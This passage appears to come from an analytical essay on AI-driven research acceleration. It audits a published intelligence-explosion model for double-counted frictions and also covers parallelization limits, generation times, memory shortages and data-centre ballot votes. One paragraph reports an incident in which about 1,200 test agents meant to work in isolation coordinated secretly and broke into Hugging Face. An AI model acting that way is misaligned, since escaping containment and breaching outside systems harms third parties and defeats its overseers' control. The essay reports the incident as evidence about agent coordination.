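Forecasters can avoid most of these errors by writing down which years of data each number in the model comes from. For each friction or speed-up, they should adjust only for how much they expect it to have changed since those years. They should measure growth in output and growth in research input over the same years. If a trend breaks partway through, they need a view on what caused the break before they choose whether to use the data from before or after it.

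| Adjustment | Model calibrated on data up to 2023 | Model calibrated on data from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster research thanks to AI | Add all of it | Add only the increase since 2026 |
| Time lost checking and debugging AI's work | Deduct from AI's contribution | Deduct only if the share of time lost will grow |
| Slow adoption of AI inside laboratories | Deduct from AI's contribution | Deduct nothing; add speed if adoption will spread |
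| Duplicated work among human researchers | Already included | Already included |

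## A published estimate checked adjustment by adjustment

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from a historical return to research of 1.4 and adjust it five times to reach a median r_cog of 1.2. They give a reason for each adjustment, so a reader can check which ones remove a tailwind, which add a friction, and whether any friction is counted twice.

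### The model

The simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. Hardware stays fixed from then on. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. After that, r_cog and p determine how the length of each doubling changes, using the same formula as before. The median p is 0.3, from a λ of 0.6 and a labour weight of one half. Davidson and Houlden draw r_cog and p separately and let β adjust, so a high p doesn't change the return estimated from history.

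The model also limits how far software can improve. Each time software doubles, r_cog falls by the same amount, and it reaches zero at the limit, which Davidson and Houlden put 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point. At the median values, r_cog drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, or just under two orders of magnitude, and progress then starts to slow.

Part of this distance comes from a list of ways AI could learn more efficiently than a human brain, such as better data or closer coordination between copies. The high guesses on the list add up to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the total to 10 because some items may describe the same gain, and frictions need the same precaution.

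They measure results in years of AI progress at recent rates. Since they attribute half of that progress to hardware, it takes six years' worth of software progress alone to equal three years of total progress. They find a 57% chance that at least three years of total progress will fit into one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years will. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

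### From 1.4 to 1.2

| Adjustment | r_cog afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 | Reflects duplicated work, rising difficulty and help from growing compute |
| Efficiency gains also make AI more capable | 2.8 | Changes the unit of progress |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 | Adds progress that the vision data leave out |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | Removes a tailwind |
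| Hardware stays at one scale | 1.7 | Removes a tailwind, possibly in part the same one |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 | Adds a friction expected after the sample ends |

The 1.4 is Erdil and colleagues' estimate for training efficiency in computer vision. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. A developer who doubles training efficiency can train a more capable model on the same hardware, and can also run it with slightly less compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest the combined benefit is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, which raises r_cog to 2.8.

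This step has the largest effect on the result, although it neither adds nor removes a friction. Without it, the final r_cog would be 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden try to check the result by counting efficiency gains alone. They lower the 1.4 to about 1, because the cost of running a model may fall more slowly than the cost of training it, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for improvements made after pretraining. They conclude that acceleration is still fairly likely. But this check omits the three cuts that the main estimate makes next, so it still includes the tailwinds that the main estimate removes. Applying those cuts in the same proportions gives an r_cog of 0.3 to 0.6, well below the threshold, so the check can't show that acceleration is likely without capability gains.

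The increase from 2.8 to 4 accounts for gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and software built around finished models. Davidson and Houlden chose its size by judgement, and they acknowledge that such gains may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The increase also counts the extra output without counting the researchers who produced it. If research on these methods grew faster than computer vision research did, the denominator should be larger too, and the increase is too big. A forecaster who replaces the 1.4 with an estimate for the whole process of building a model should drop this step, because that estimate already includes the gains.

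The cut from 4 to 3 removes the boost that the vision researchers got from being able to run more experiments every year. Davidson and Houlden take off only a quarter because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of the best current models, and the number of experiments that large has not grown. They also think that work done after pretraining depends less on compute.

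Taking off a quarter isn't double counting, but it may be too little. With a labour weight of one half, it is correct only if the number of useful experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. If both grew at the same rate, r_cog should be halved to 2, and the final figure would be 0.8.

The next cut accounts for hardware staying fixed. Whenever much larger computers became available, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at that scale, and the easy ones had not yet been found. On fixed hardware, researchers no longer get these new opportunities. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI estimated that it doubled every nine months. Davidson and Houlden multiply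 r_cog by 9/16, which lowers it from 3 to 1.7.

The last reduction accounts for returns worsening between now and full automation. Improvements get harder to find more quickly in most technologies than in software, and Davidson and Houlden expect software to become more like the rest. They assume r_cog falls linearly to zero over ten orders of magnitude of progress. Three of those would pass by 2030, which lowers the estimate by about 0.5.

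The discount does not repeat the rising difficulty already in the 1.4. The historical estimate assumes that difficulty rises at a constant rate with each doubling, whereas the discount assumes that the rate itself will increase. The comparison with other technologies carries a subtler risk of double counting. If their returns are lower partly because they never had computing power that grew as fast as AI's, the comparison reflects the same loss of compute growth as the two compute cuts. However, Davidson and Houlden use the comparison only as a reason to expect worse returns, and get the size of the discount from the distance to the limits.

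### Do the two compute cuts overlap?

Together, the two compute cuts divide r_cog by 2.4, somewhat less than the threefold correction in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Both cuts respond to the same fact, that researchers had more computing power every year. If they described exactly the same effect, only the larger should stay:

4 × 9/16 = 2.25

2.25 × 0.7 = 1.6

The 0.7 represents the last discount, which removes a tenth of r_cog for each of three orders of magnitude. The result is an illustrative upper bound, not an estimate by Davidson and Houlden. Complete overlap would have lowered their median from about 1.6 to 1.2.

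The two cuts are probably distinct. One is about how many experiments researchers can run, and the other is about how large the largest can be. A company could triple its small experiments without buying a bigger cluster. It could also gain access to a bigger cluster, discover an algorithm that works only at that scale, and run no more experiments than before. The OpenAI measurement supports this. It removes much of the benefit of scale by holding performance fixed, but the researchers who achieved the gains it measures still had more compute for experiments each year. The 16-month figure therefore still includes the benefit of that growth in compute, which the cut from 4 to 3 is meant to remove.

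The order of the cuts doesn't cause double counting either, because they multiply, so the second applies only to what is left after the first. The calculation removes nothing twice if extra experiments help equally with algorithms that depend on scale and those that don't.

The evidence behind the numbers separates the adjustments less cleanly. The factor of 9/16 comes from two studies with different methods, so it may include differences unrelated to hardware. Davidson and Houlden add that reaching a fixed level of performance takes less hardware every year, so progress on truly fixed hardware might be slightly faster than OpenAI's figure. No separate measurement supports the cut from 4 to 3, and it is hard to judge how much growing compute has helped research by considering only the number of experiments and ignoring their size.

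The two cuts may therefore overlap partly, but probably not completely. If half of the smaller cut repeated the larger one, r_cog would be about 1.4. A company could measure the two effects separately by giving some teams more compute for small experiments and letting others run larger ones.

### A discount for years the model already simulates

The main model starts at full automation, so it needs an allowance for the easy improvements that researchers will use up before then. Davidson and Houlden also run a version that starts earlier, when AI speeds up research by only 10%. This boost rises over five years to its full value of 2 to 32. In this version, r_cog falls within the simulation as software improves, so keeping the last discount would count the same decline twice. They therefore drop it, which returns the median to 1.7, with a range of 0.57 to 5.1.

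Dropping it is correct, but the results don't isolate the effect of doing so, because the distance to the limits changes too. Software is less advanced at the earlier starting point, so Davidson and Houlden raise the median distance from 11 orders of magnitude to 14. They suggest that the higher r_cog and the greater distance explain why this version predicts faster progress.

| Outcome | Main model | Gradual start | With retraining |
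|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 17% | 32% | 19% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 48% | 41% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 24% | 14% |

The main model's figures come from the runs used for comparison, two of which are a point below the headline results.

The two versions also give different values of r_cog at full automation. If software starts 14 orders of magnitude from its limits and covers three of them, r_cog falls from 1.7 to 1.7 × 11/14, or about 1.3. The main model gives 1.2 because its discount divides by ten, roughly the distance left at full automation, instead of 14, the distance from today. Using 14 in both places would raise the main estimate slightly.

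The gradual version may count a speed-up twice. Its published equations include the full feedback from software to research labour starting at the first step, when people still do nearly all the research. They then multiply the result by the rising boost, which also represents AI's help with research. With p at 0.3 and r_cog held at 1.7, the feedback alone would make progress more than five times faster after 20 doublings, or five years of progress at the recent pace. The decline in r_cog would reduce this, but the speed-up at full automation could still be well above the intended 2 to 32 times.

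There is also an error in the other direction. The boost rises because compute grows 4,096-fold over the five years, but the r_cog of 1.7 includes both cuts that assume compute has stopped growing. Those cuts should not apply until the growth ends, unless the boost already accounts for everything the extra compute contributes. The increase from 17% to 32% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing one repeated discount.

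### Training time at the start and afterwards

A new generation of AI needs training before it can contribute to research. Davidson and Houlden say their initial speed-up already allows for this delay, so lowering the speed-up again for training time would be double counting. But as progress accelerates, training runs of the same length would increasingly slow it down. Their retraining version adds only this increase in friction, as the correction factor for a changing friction does.

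It assumes that developers use enough of their efficiency gains to halve training time whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after N doublings of software, it now doubles after N + 1.

The extra doubling makes little difference because N is usually large. Davidson and Houlden put N at about five in a typical acceleration, with r_cog at 2.5. Each doubling of software then takes about 90% as long as the last, compared with 88% without retraining. When r_cog is 1.2, N is 20 and the effect of retraining is too small to notice.

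Retraining raises the chance of ten years of progress within one year, from 17% to 19%. This delay can make rapid progress more likely because the model assumes that when progress slows, developers can let training runs get longer again and use the saved efficiency for capability. Retraining therefore softens the slowdown as well as the acceleration. A difference of a point or two may also be chance, since the model draws its parameters at random.

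The retraining version would still understate the problem if developers couldn't shorten training in step with progress.

### Compute limits already in the initial speed-up

The median speed-up of 8 is small for a 900-fold increase in labour. The estimates behind it already account for artificial researchers competing for the same computers, so reducing it further for that reason would count the same friction twice.

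| Method | Speed-up in software progress | Allowance for scarce compute |
|---|---|---|
| Five researchers, overall estimate | 10 | Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint |
| The same researchers, source by source | 28 | Interviewers asked how to get around the constraint |
| AI Futures Project survey | 21 | Researchers estimated how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them |
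| AI Futures Project list of gains | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman researcher | Included explicitly |
| Cobb-Douglas calculation | 15 | Labour has a weight of only one half |

The Cobb-Douglas calculation already accounts for the need for compute by giving labour a weight of 0.5. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8, where the 0.6 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Making each researcher think 30 times faster adds no duplication, so it contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Multiplying the two gives 15. If compute didn't matter, labour would have a weight of 1 and the result would be about 231. Capping the 15 because experiments need computers would therefore count the same constraint twice.

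Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One said experiments were already queuing for compute, so abundant labour would not speed up progress enormously. The researchers' estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplies half of all progress, so they double that mean to get the software speed-up.

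Doubling slightly overstates the software speedup. The interviewers told the researchers that compute would keep growing at its usual rate with or without the artificial workforce. Hardware would then still supply its usual half of today's pace, so software progress would have to become nine times faster, rather than ten, to make total progress five times faster. The same correction turns 28 into 27. A bigger problem with the 28 is that most of the separate estimates in Forethought's list refer only to the experimental part of a project. Removing every bug, for example, might make experiments twice as fast without making the whole project twice as fast.

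The answers also assume growing compute, so they include progress from added hardware that the simulation excludes by freezing hardware. This matters little for speed in the first weeks, which depends on how much compute a company has at the time, but it matters more for answers about long periods. One researcher expected three years of progress to take 0.3 years, a tenfold speed-up, but ten years of progress to take three or four, which is only about threefold. Another expected three years of progress to take two, and 30 years to take ten, so the speed-up doubled from 1.5 to 3.

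Long-run answers average over everything that happens after automation begins, including any later slowdown or acceleration. The model already represents those changes with r_cog, so using a long-run answer as the initial speed would count them twice. Only the estimates for short periods are suitable.

Davidson and Houlden choose a median below most of the figures in the table because they expect weaker AI systems to have already found some of the easiest improvements by the time research is fully automated. This resembles the last discount in the r_cog calculation, but both can apply without double counting. Using up easy improvements lowers the initial speed of progress, and it may also make returns fall faster afterward.

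If a sceptic has evidence that compute is a tighter constraint than the five researchers believed, they should use that evidence to replace the researchers' estimates. Halving the 8 just because compute is scarce would double count a constraint the researchers already considered. The speed-up is relative to 2020 to 2024, so a forecaster who starts from the pace of research in late 2026 has to divide out however much AI has sped up research since then.

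### How much a repeated discount changes

Suppose a reader sees that the simulation freezes compute, overlooks the two cuts that already account for this, and reduces r_cog by another quarter, lowering its median from 1.2 to 0.9. The table compares this mistaken value with three others, using a p of 0.3 and an initial speed-up of 8. The first doubling then takes about 11 days.

| Median r_cog | How a forecaster might get it | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 3 years of AI progress | Time for 10 years of AI progress | Chance that progress accelerates at first |
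|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Omit the discount for the years before full automation | 92% | 4 months | 5 months | 74% |
| 1.6 | Keep only the larger compute cut | 92% | 4 months | 5 months | 71% |
| 1.2 | Follow Davidson and Houlden | 97% | 6 months | 10 months | 58% |
| 0.9 | Deduct a quarter for scarce compute again | 102% | 12 months | 7 years | 45% |

These times assume a constant r_cog. In the model, r_cog falls as software approaches its limits, so the times would be longer, especially for ten years' worth of progress. The chances in the last column assume that r_cog could be three times higher or lower than each median, the same spread that Davidson and Houlden use.

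The repeated discount distorts the ten-year forecast far more than the three-year one. Three years of progress depend mainly on the initial speed-up, and software can complete the required 24 doublings in about a year even while it is slowing down. Ten years of progress require 80 doublings, so a difference of a few percent per doubling accumulates for much longer, enough to separate a forecast of ten months from one of seven years.

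## Research limits that appear only at speeds history never reached

Most models of an intelligence explosion take a λ from modest growth in research and apply it to a jump that no field has experienced. Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate that six years' worth of AI progress might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million more capable ones, each thinking 120 times as fast. By comparison, Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

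A friction that starts only at such numbers deserves a separate discount, but its size is hard to estimate.

### How far a fitted λ reaches

Chan and colleagues warn that the standard law of motion comes from economies in which research grew by a few percent a year, as does *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. At that pace, a field has decades to work out how to use its new members, for example by splitting into specialities or building shared laboratories. A λ estimated from such data describes how progress responds when research has time to reorganize, so it probably overstates the response to a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a year.

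AI companies have grown much faster, but over a short range. OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, or about 12-fold in total. A thousandfold increase is nearly three times as large on a logarithmic scale, and all of it lies beyond the range of these data.

The formula clearly fails at some scale. With λ at 0.6, a company with 100,000 times as many researchers would make a year's progress in under nine hours, and one with ten billion times as many would do it in half a minute. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They are surely right, but their objection doesn't establish whether the formula fails at ten times today's research effort or at ten million times.

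The assumption that λ is constant may also fail gradually. In one calculation, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* holds λ at 0.75 while research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, or almost ten-million-fold in total. The result is more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a growing AI workforce might split up the most easily divided tasks first, causing λ to fall. If λ were 0.6 for the first tenfold increase, 0.4 for the next and 0.2 for the one after that, a thousandfold increase would make progress 16 times faster, compared with 63 times faster if λ stayed at 0.6.

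### A ceiling on useful research

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes a sharper limit. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, carry these out at the same time and combine the results. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. Trammell calls the means of dividing research, doing it in parallel and combining the results parallelization technology. An example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project.

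The useful amount of research is then whichever is scarcer: the raw research input R, or the largest input that current parallelization technology can absorb, M. The law of motion becomes

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × min(R, M)^λ

Trammell illustrates this with the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, which would raise M.

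Duplicated work, which r already includes, makes each additional researcher less useful. Above the ceiling, additional researchers add nothing at all.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and research input grows 1,000-fold. The standard model predicts that progress becomes 1,000^0.6 ≈ 63 times faster. If the field can absorb only 50 times its original input, progress becomes 50^0.6 ≈ 10 times faster.

| Research input relative to the start | Speed without a ceiling | Speed with a ceiling at 50 |
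|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 16 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 10 |

If the historical data stop at a thirtyfold increase, the two models fit them equally well. So does a model with its ceiling at 31 or at a billion, and more measurements from the same range won't distinguish them. In the correction factor, f_h is zero and f_f is 83%, so the forecaster should apply the full discount.

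A smoother limit would affect the data only slightly. Ho and Whitfill describe an earlier model by Trammell in which useful research depends on both research input and software quality, with no sudden cut-off, and they note that it is harder to estimate. As an illustration, suppose useful input is R × M / (R + M), with M still at 50. The measured λ would then fall from 0.59 at the original input to 0.50 after a tenfold increase. The standard error on λ in the American productivity data was 0.82, too large for a change of 0.09 to be detected.

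Forecasters can still double count this friction. Over the whole thousandfold increase, the ceiling has the same effect as lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.34. A forecaster who lowers λ to 0.34 because coordination breaks down at large scale, and then also imposes the ceiling, gets a speed-up of less than 4.

Unlike Trammell's ceiling, the one in Tadepalli's model comes from tasks that only people can do. With 90% of tasks automated and an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research to about 370 times what the human researchers could do alone. This ceiling disappears at full automation, when Trammell's is most likely to bind, so deducting for both isn't double counting.

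### Whether the ceiling can keep up

A fixed ceiling would end any explosion, but better technology should raise it. Trammell describes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
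- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Suppose that after full automation, research input rises in proportion to A and the ceiling rises in proportion to A^m. Once the ceiling binds, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λm − β), so progress accelerates only if m is larger than β/λ, which equals 1/r. The table uses a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, so r is 1.5.

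| m | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling relative to the first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 87% | 29% | Explosion, as in the standard model |
| 0.8 | 95% | 61% | Slower explosion |
| 0.67 | 100% | 100% | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 107% | 187% | Progress slows down |

### What past growth rates still settle

A ceiling can only reduce the useful amount of research. If software efficiency has grown more slowly than research input, so that r is below 1, there will be no explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model either. The labour-only return of 0.32 from OpenAI's figures, if correct, is evidence against an explosion however parallelization technology develops.

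An r above 1 is no longer enough for acceleration, which also depends on m. The closer r is to 1, the less the ceiling can lag behind software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's median r_cog of 1.2 implies acceleration only if the ceiling rises at least 83% as fast as software efficiency. With the publication-based return of 1.89 for language models, 53% would be enough. Nobody knows the actual figure, and Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied it.

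This assumes that the ceiling did not bind in the past. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment was usually the tighter constraint, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. In a field where the ceiling did bind, useful research grew more slowly than the number of researchers, which lowered the measured r. Deducting the whole effect again would be double counting.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

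Trammell gives two main reasons for the ceiling in AI research: a million AI researchers have to agree on who does what and learn from each other's results, and many computations can't begin until others finish. A company with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but it needs technical advances, such as faster chips, to finish each one sooner. It also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even with a single bit per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store or test.

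Training time was only a minor delay in the historical data, but the discount for it grows quickly once AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose each round of improvement took six months, with five months of work that AI can speed up and one month of training that it can't. If AI does the work 30 times as fast, the five months shrink to five days. Training still takes a month, so the round takes 35 days, and progress is only about five times faster.

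Waiting reduced research speed by 17% from its potential in the historical data, and reduces it by 86% in the forecast. The correction factor is therefore 0.14/0.83, or 0.17, which lowers the speed-up from 30 to 5.1. A forecaster who double counts by deducting the full 86% gets 4.3, while one who assumes that the historical data already account for training time gets 30. When a minor friction becomes the dominant one, ignoring the increase causes a much larger error than counting its small historical effect twice.

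The example assumes the wait stays at a month, but Forethought and the retraining version of Davidson and Houlden's simulation assume developers shorten it as algorithms improve. If developers halved the wait to 15 days, the speed-up would rise from five to nine. They could also keep improving an existing model after pretraining instead of starting a new one. Chan and colleagues mention both options, but find no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes would slow progress and consider it unclear how much the workarounds can help.

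### The time between rounds of improvement

Ord asks what happens if no round of the feedback loop can take less than some minimum time. His central quantity is the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. The standard equations have no generation time. In them, improvement is continuous, and every tiny gain immediately starts to produce the next.

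For growth to reach infinity by some date, infinitely many rounds have to finish before then. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined artificial researchers doubling the speed of their own computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Growth then never reaches infinity, however much each round achieves.

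Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

With a minimum generation time, progress eventually stops accelerating but can remain rapid. Suppose each round doubles software efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later round takes 80% as long as the last. Without a minimum, efficiency would reach infinity after 30 months. If no round can take less than a month, the acceleration stops after about 26 months, and efficiency then doubles every month, or roughly 4,000-fold a year. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade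 of progress each year. For forecasting whether AI will improve dangerously fast, the existence of a minimum may therefore matter less than how far generation time can fall before reaching it.

The forecasts with and without the minimum agree for the first 26 months, so data from that period couldn't be used to choose between them. Ord argues more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity unless the forecaster already knows the form of the equation. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard model would suggest an approach to infinity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would stay finite at every date. Ord still counts measured acceleration as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests that governments require AI companies to report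 their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Could AI researchers avoid these limits?

AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. In the earlier example, raising it from 50 to 500 would increase the speed-up from 10 to 42.

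A single jump could be enough in practice. Suppose it leaves the ceiling ten times higher than the research input, and the ceiling then rises in proportion to A^0.8. Research input won't reach the ceiling until software efficiency has improved 100,000-fold, and software may be close to its physical limits by then. If the ceiling stays fixed after the jump, research input reaches it after a tenfold improvement.

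Some evidence suggests that AI agents can organize themselves in large numbers. Chan and colleagues recount a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But hacking differs from research, and the incident doesn't show how much faster 1,200 agents would make discoveries than 100 would.

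Copies are also much more likely than human researchers to make the same mistakes as one another. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A λ estimated from varied human researchers may therefore be too high for a workforce of near-identical copies, at least until developers learn to make them more diverse, as Trammell expects they eventually will. On the other hand, AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies, as human researchers do. Automation could therefore remove a friction that is present in the historical data, and some economic models suggest that this would speed up progress a great deal.

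Limits on parallel work also matter less if AI progress comes from better researchers instead of more of them. When λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress about 1.5 times faster. If one improvement in capability helps as much as that doubling, ten such improvements make progress 64 times faster. Davidson and Houlden's simulation converts the ten improvements into a thousandfold increase in researchers, even if no company could usefully employ that many.

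This conversion could make the standard model more accurate than it looks. The model wrongly assumes that extra copies always help, but this causes little error if most of its "copies" really stand for greater capability and each gain in capability keeps helping as much as the last. We can't confirm the second condition from historical data, which include no researchers more capable than the best humans. Chan and colleagues suggest that capability gains might be worth more than the conversion implies, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill caution that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r if intelligence is the right measure of progress.

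A forecaster who accepts the conversion should apply the ceiling only to actual copies. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with 30 times as many researchers, so a ceiling at 50 times would have no effect at first. The simulated researchers' faster thinking doesn't require more coordination, but it is subject to the other limit, because thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

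### Measuring the ceiling with teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers would measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period and look for the size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They would then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how much that size increases. This last step matters most for an explosion, because only it gives information about m.

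The limits of parallel work are hard to separate from the rising difficulty of research. In a fixed period, a larger group gets further and so reaches harder problems, which makes it look less productive. One solution is to measure how long each group takes to reach the same level of efficiency. All groups then face the same difficulties, so β doesn't affect the comparison.

If ten agents take ten days and λ is 0.6, a hundred agents should take two and a half days. Ten thousand should take just under four hours if all of them can contribute, but about 23 hours if only 500 can.

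The experimenters would also have to decide how much compute to provide. If every group gets the same fixed amount, the larger groups will be short of compute as well as harder to coordinate, and the measured λ will reflect both. A forecaster who used that λ and then deducted separately for scarce experiment compute would count the shortage twice. Giving each agent a fixed allowance avoids this problem but makes the largest groups expensive.

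NanoGPT also trains far faster than a frontier model. An experiment on it could show how well agents divide and combine their work, but it would provide much less evidence about delays from three-month training runs.

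## Frictions that appear only when the whole economy changes

When one laboratory orders more chips, the price hardly changes, but when the whole AI industry does, the price rises for everyone. A parameter estimated from one company's records therefore leaves out limits that appear only when all companies expand together.

Suppose the supply of a component is fixed for a year, and buyers outside AI spend the same total amount on it whatever the price. If AI companies use 1% of the supply and double their purchases, the price rises by about 1%. If they use 30%, the same doubling raises the price by 75%. If they use half, doubling their purchases leaves none for anyone else.

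### Memory chips and the price of a phone

Memory chips are now close to the last case. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for DRAM (working memory) and NAND (storage), according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, an increase of about 50% in two years. Shipments fall by almost a quarter over the same period, from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027. Makers of other phone parts lose sales too. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) describes the effect on companies that design phone processors.

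Phone prices are a poor measure of how much the shortage costs AI companies. The average price is rising partly because cheap models are disappearing. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Memory is also only part of a phone's cost. The figures do show that phone buyers have so far borne much of the shortage that AI demand creates, and new memory capacity will probably go to AI and servers first.

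AI companies can't increase their memory supply for long by displacing other buyers. If they already get half the memory, taking the rest would only double their supply. At the pace of OpenAI's recent compute growth, one doubling takes about six months. The industry's use of memory surely grows more slowly than one leading company's compute, but eventually it can't grow faster than memory production. IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease until the second half of 2028.

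A forecaster should model a memory shortage as slower growth in compute and leave the return to research unchanged. In the Cobb-Douglas model fitted to OpenAI's figures, software efficiency growth after full automation settles at about 1.8 a year if compute keeps growing at 1.3 a year. If shortages cut compute growth to 1.0, software growth settles at about 1.4. A forecaster who also lowers the return to research by a quarter because memory is scarce counts the shortage twice and gets 0.9.

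A forecast that already holds hardware fixed needs no deduction for a memory shortage. It assumes that nobody buys more chips, so the price of additional chips doesn't affect the result.

### Voters and data centres

Political resistance has also grown with the industry. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters decided against data centres on 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

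Opponents of data centres complain about problems that grow as more are built. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity prices and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. Fifty data centres in a region may noticeably raise electricity bills even if one does not. Data on AI progress up to 2024 therefore reflect very little of this friction, and a forecast that relies on rapid construction needs a separate allowance for it.

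The votes don't show how large that allowance should be. Measures reach the ballot where residents have already organized against a project, so 40 defeats out of 41 are weak evidence about the average town. A developer who loses in one town can also build in another. Suppose local opposition delays a tenth of all new capacity by six months while total capacity doubles every year. Capacity at every date is then about 3% lower than it would have been without the opposition. If opposition stops that tenth altogether, capacity is 10% lower. In both cases capacity still doubles every year, and growth slows only if the blocked share keeps rising.

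State-wide restrictions could have that effect, because developers would have fewer places to go. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a halt to construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end the sales tax exemption for data centres, an exemption whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion. A halt would limit how much companies can build, while ending the exemption would make building more expensive. A forecaster who lowers their estimate of compute growth because of the halt would be double counting if they also applied the tax to the data centres that the halt prevents.

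### The cost of expanding quickly

*GATE*, the economic model whose software equations served earlier as an example of recalibration, represents such supply limits with adjustment costs. These make hardware more expensive when the economy tries to add it quickly. If x is the amount of new hardware bought in a year as a share of the existing stock, the average cost of a unit rises by a factor of

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

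The parameter a determines how soon expansion becomes difficult, and χ determines how steeply costs then rise. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production.

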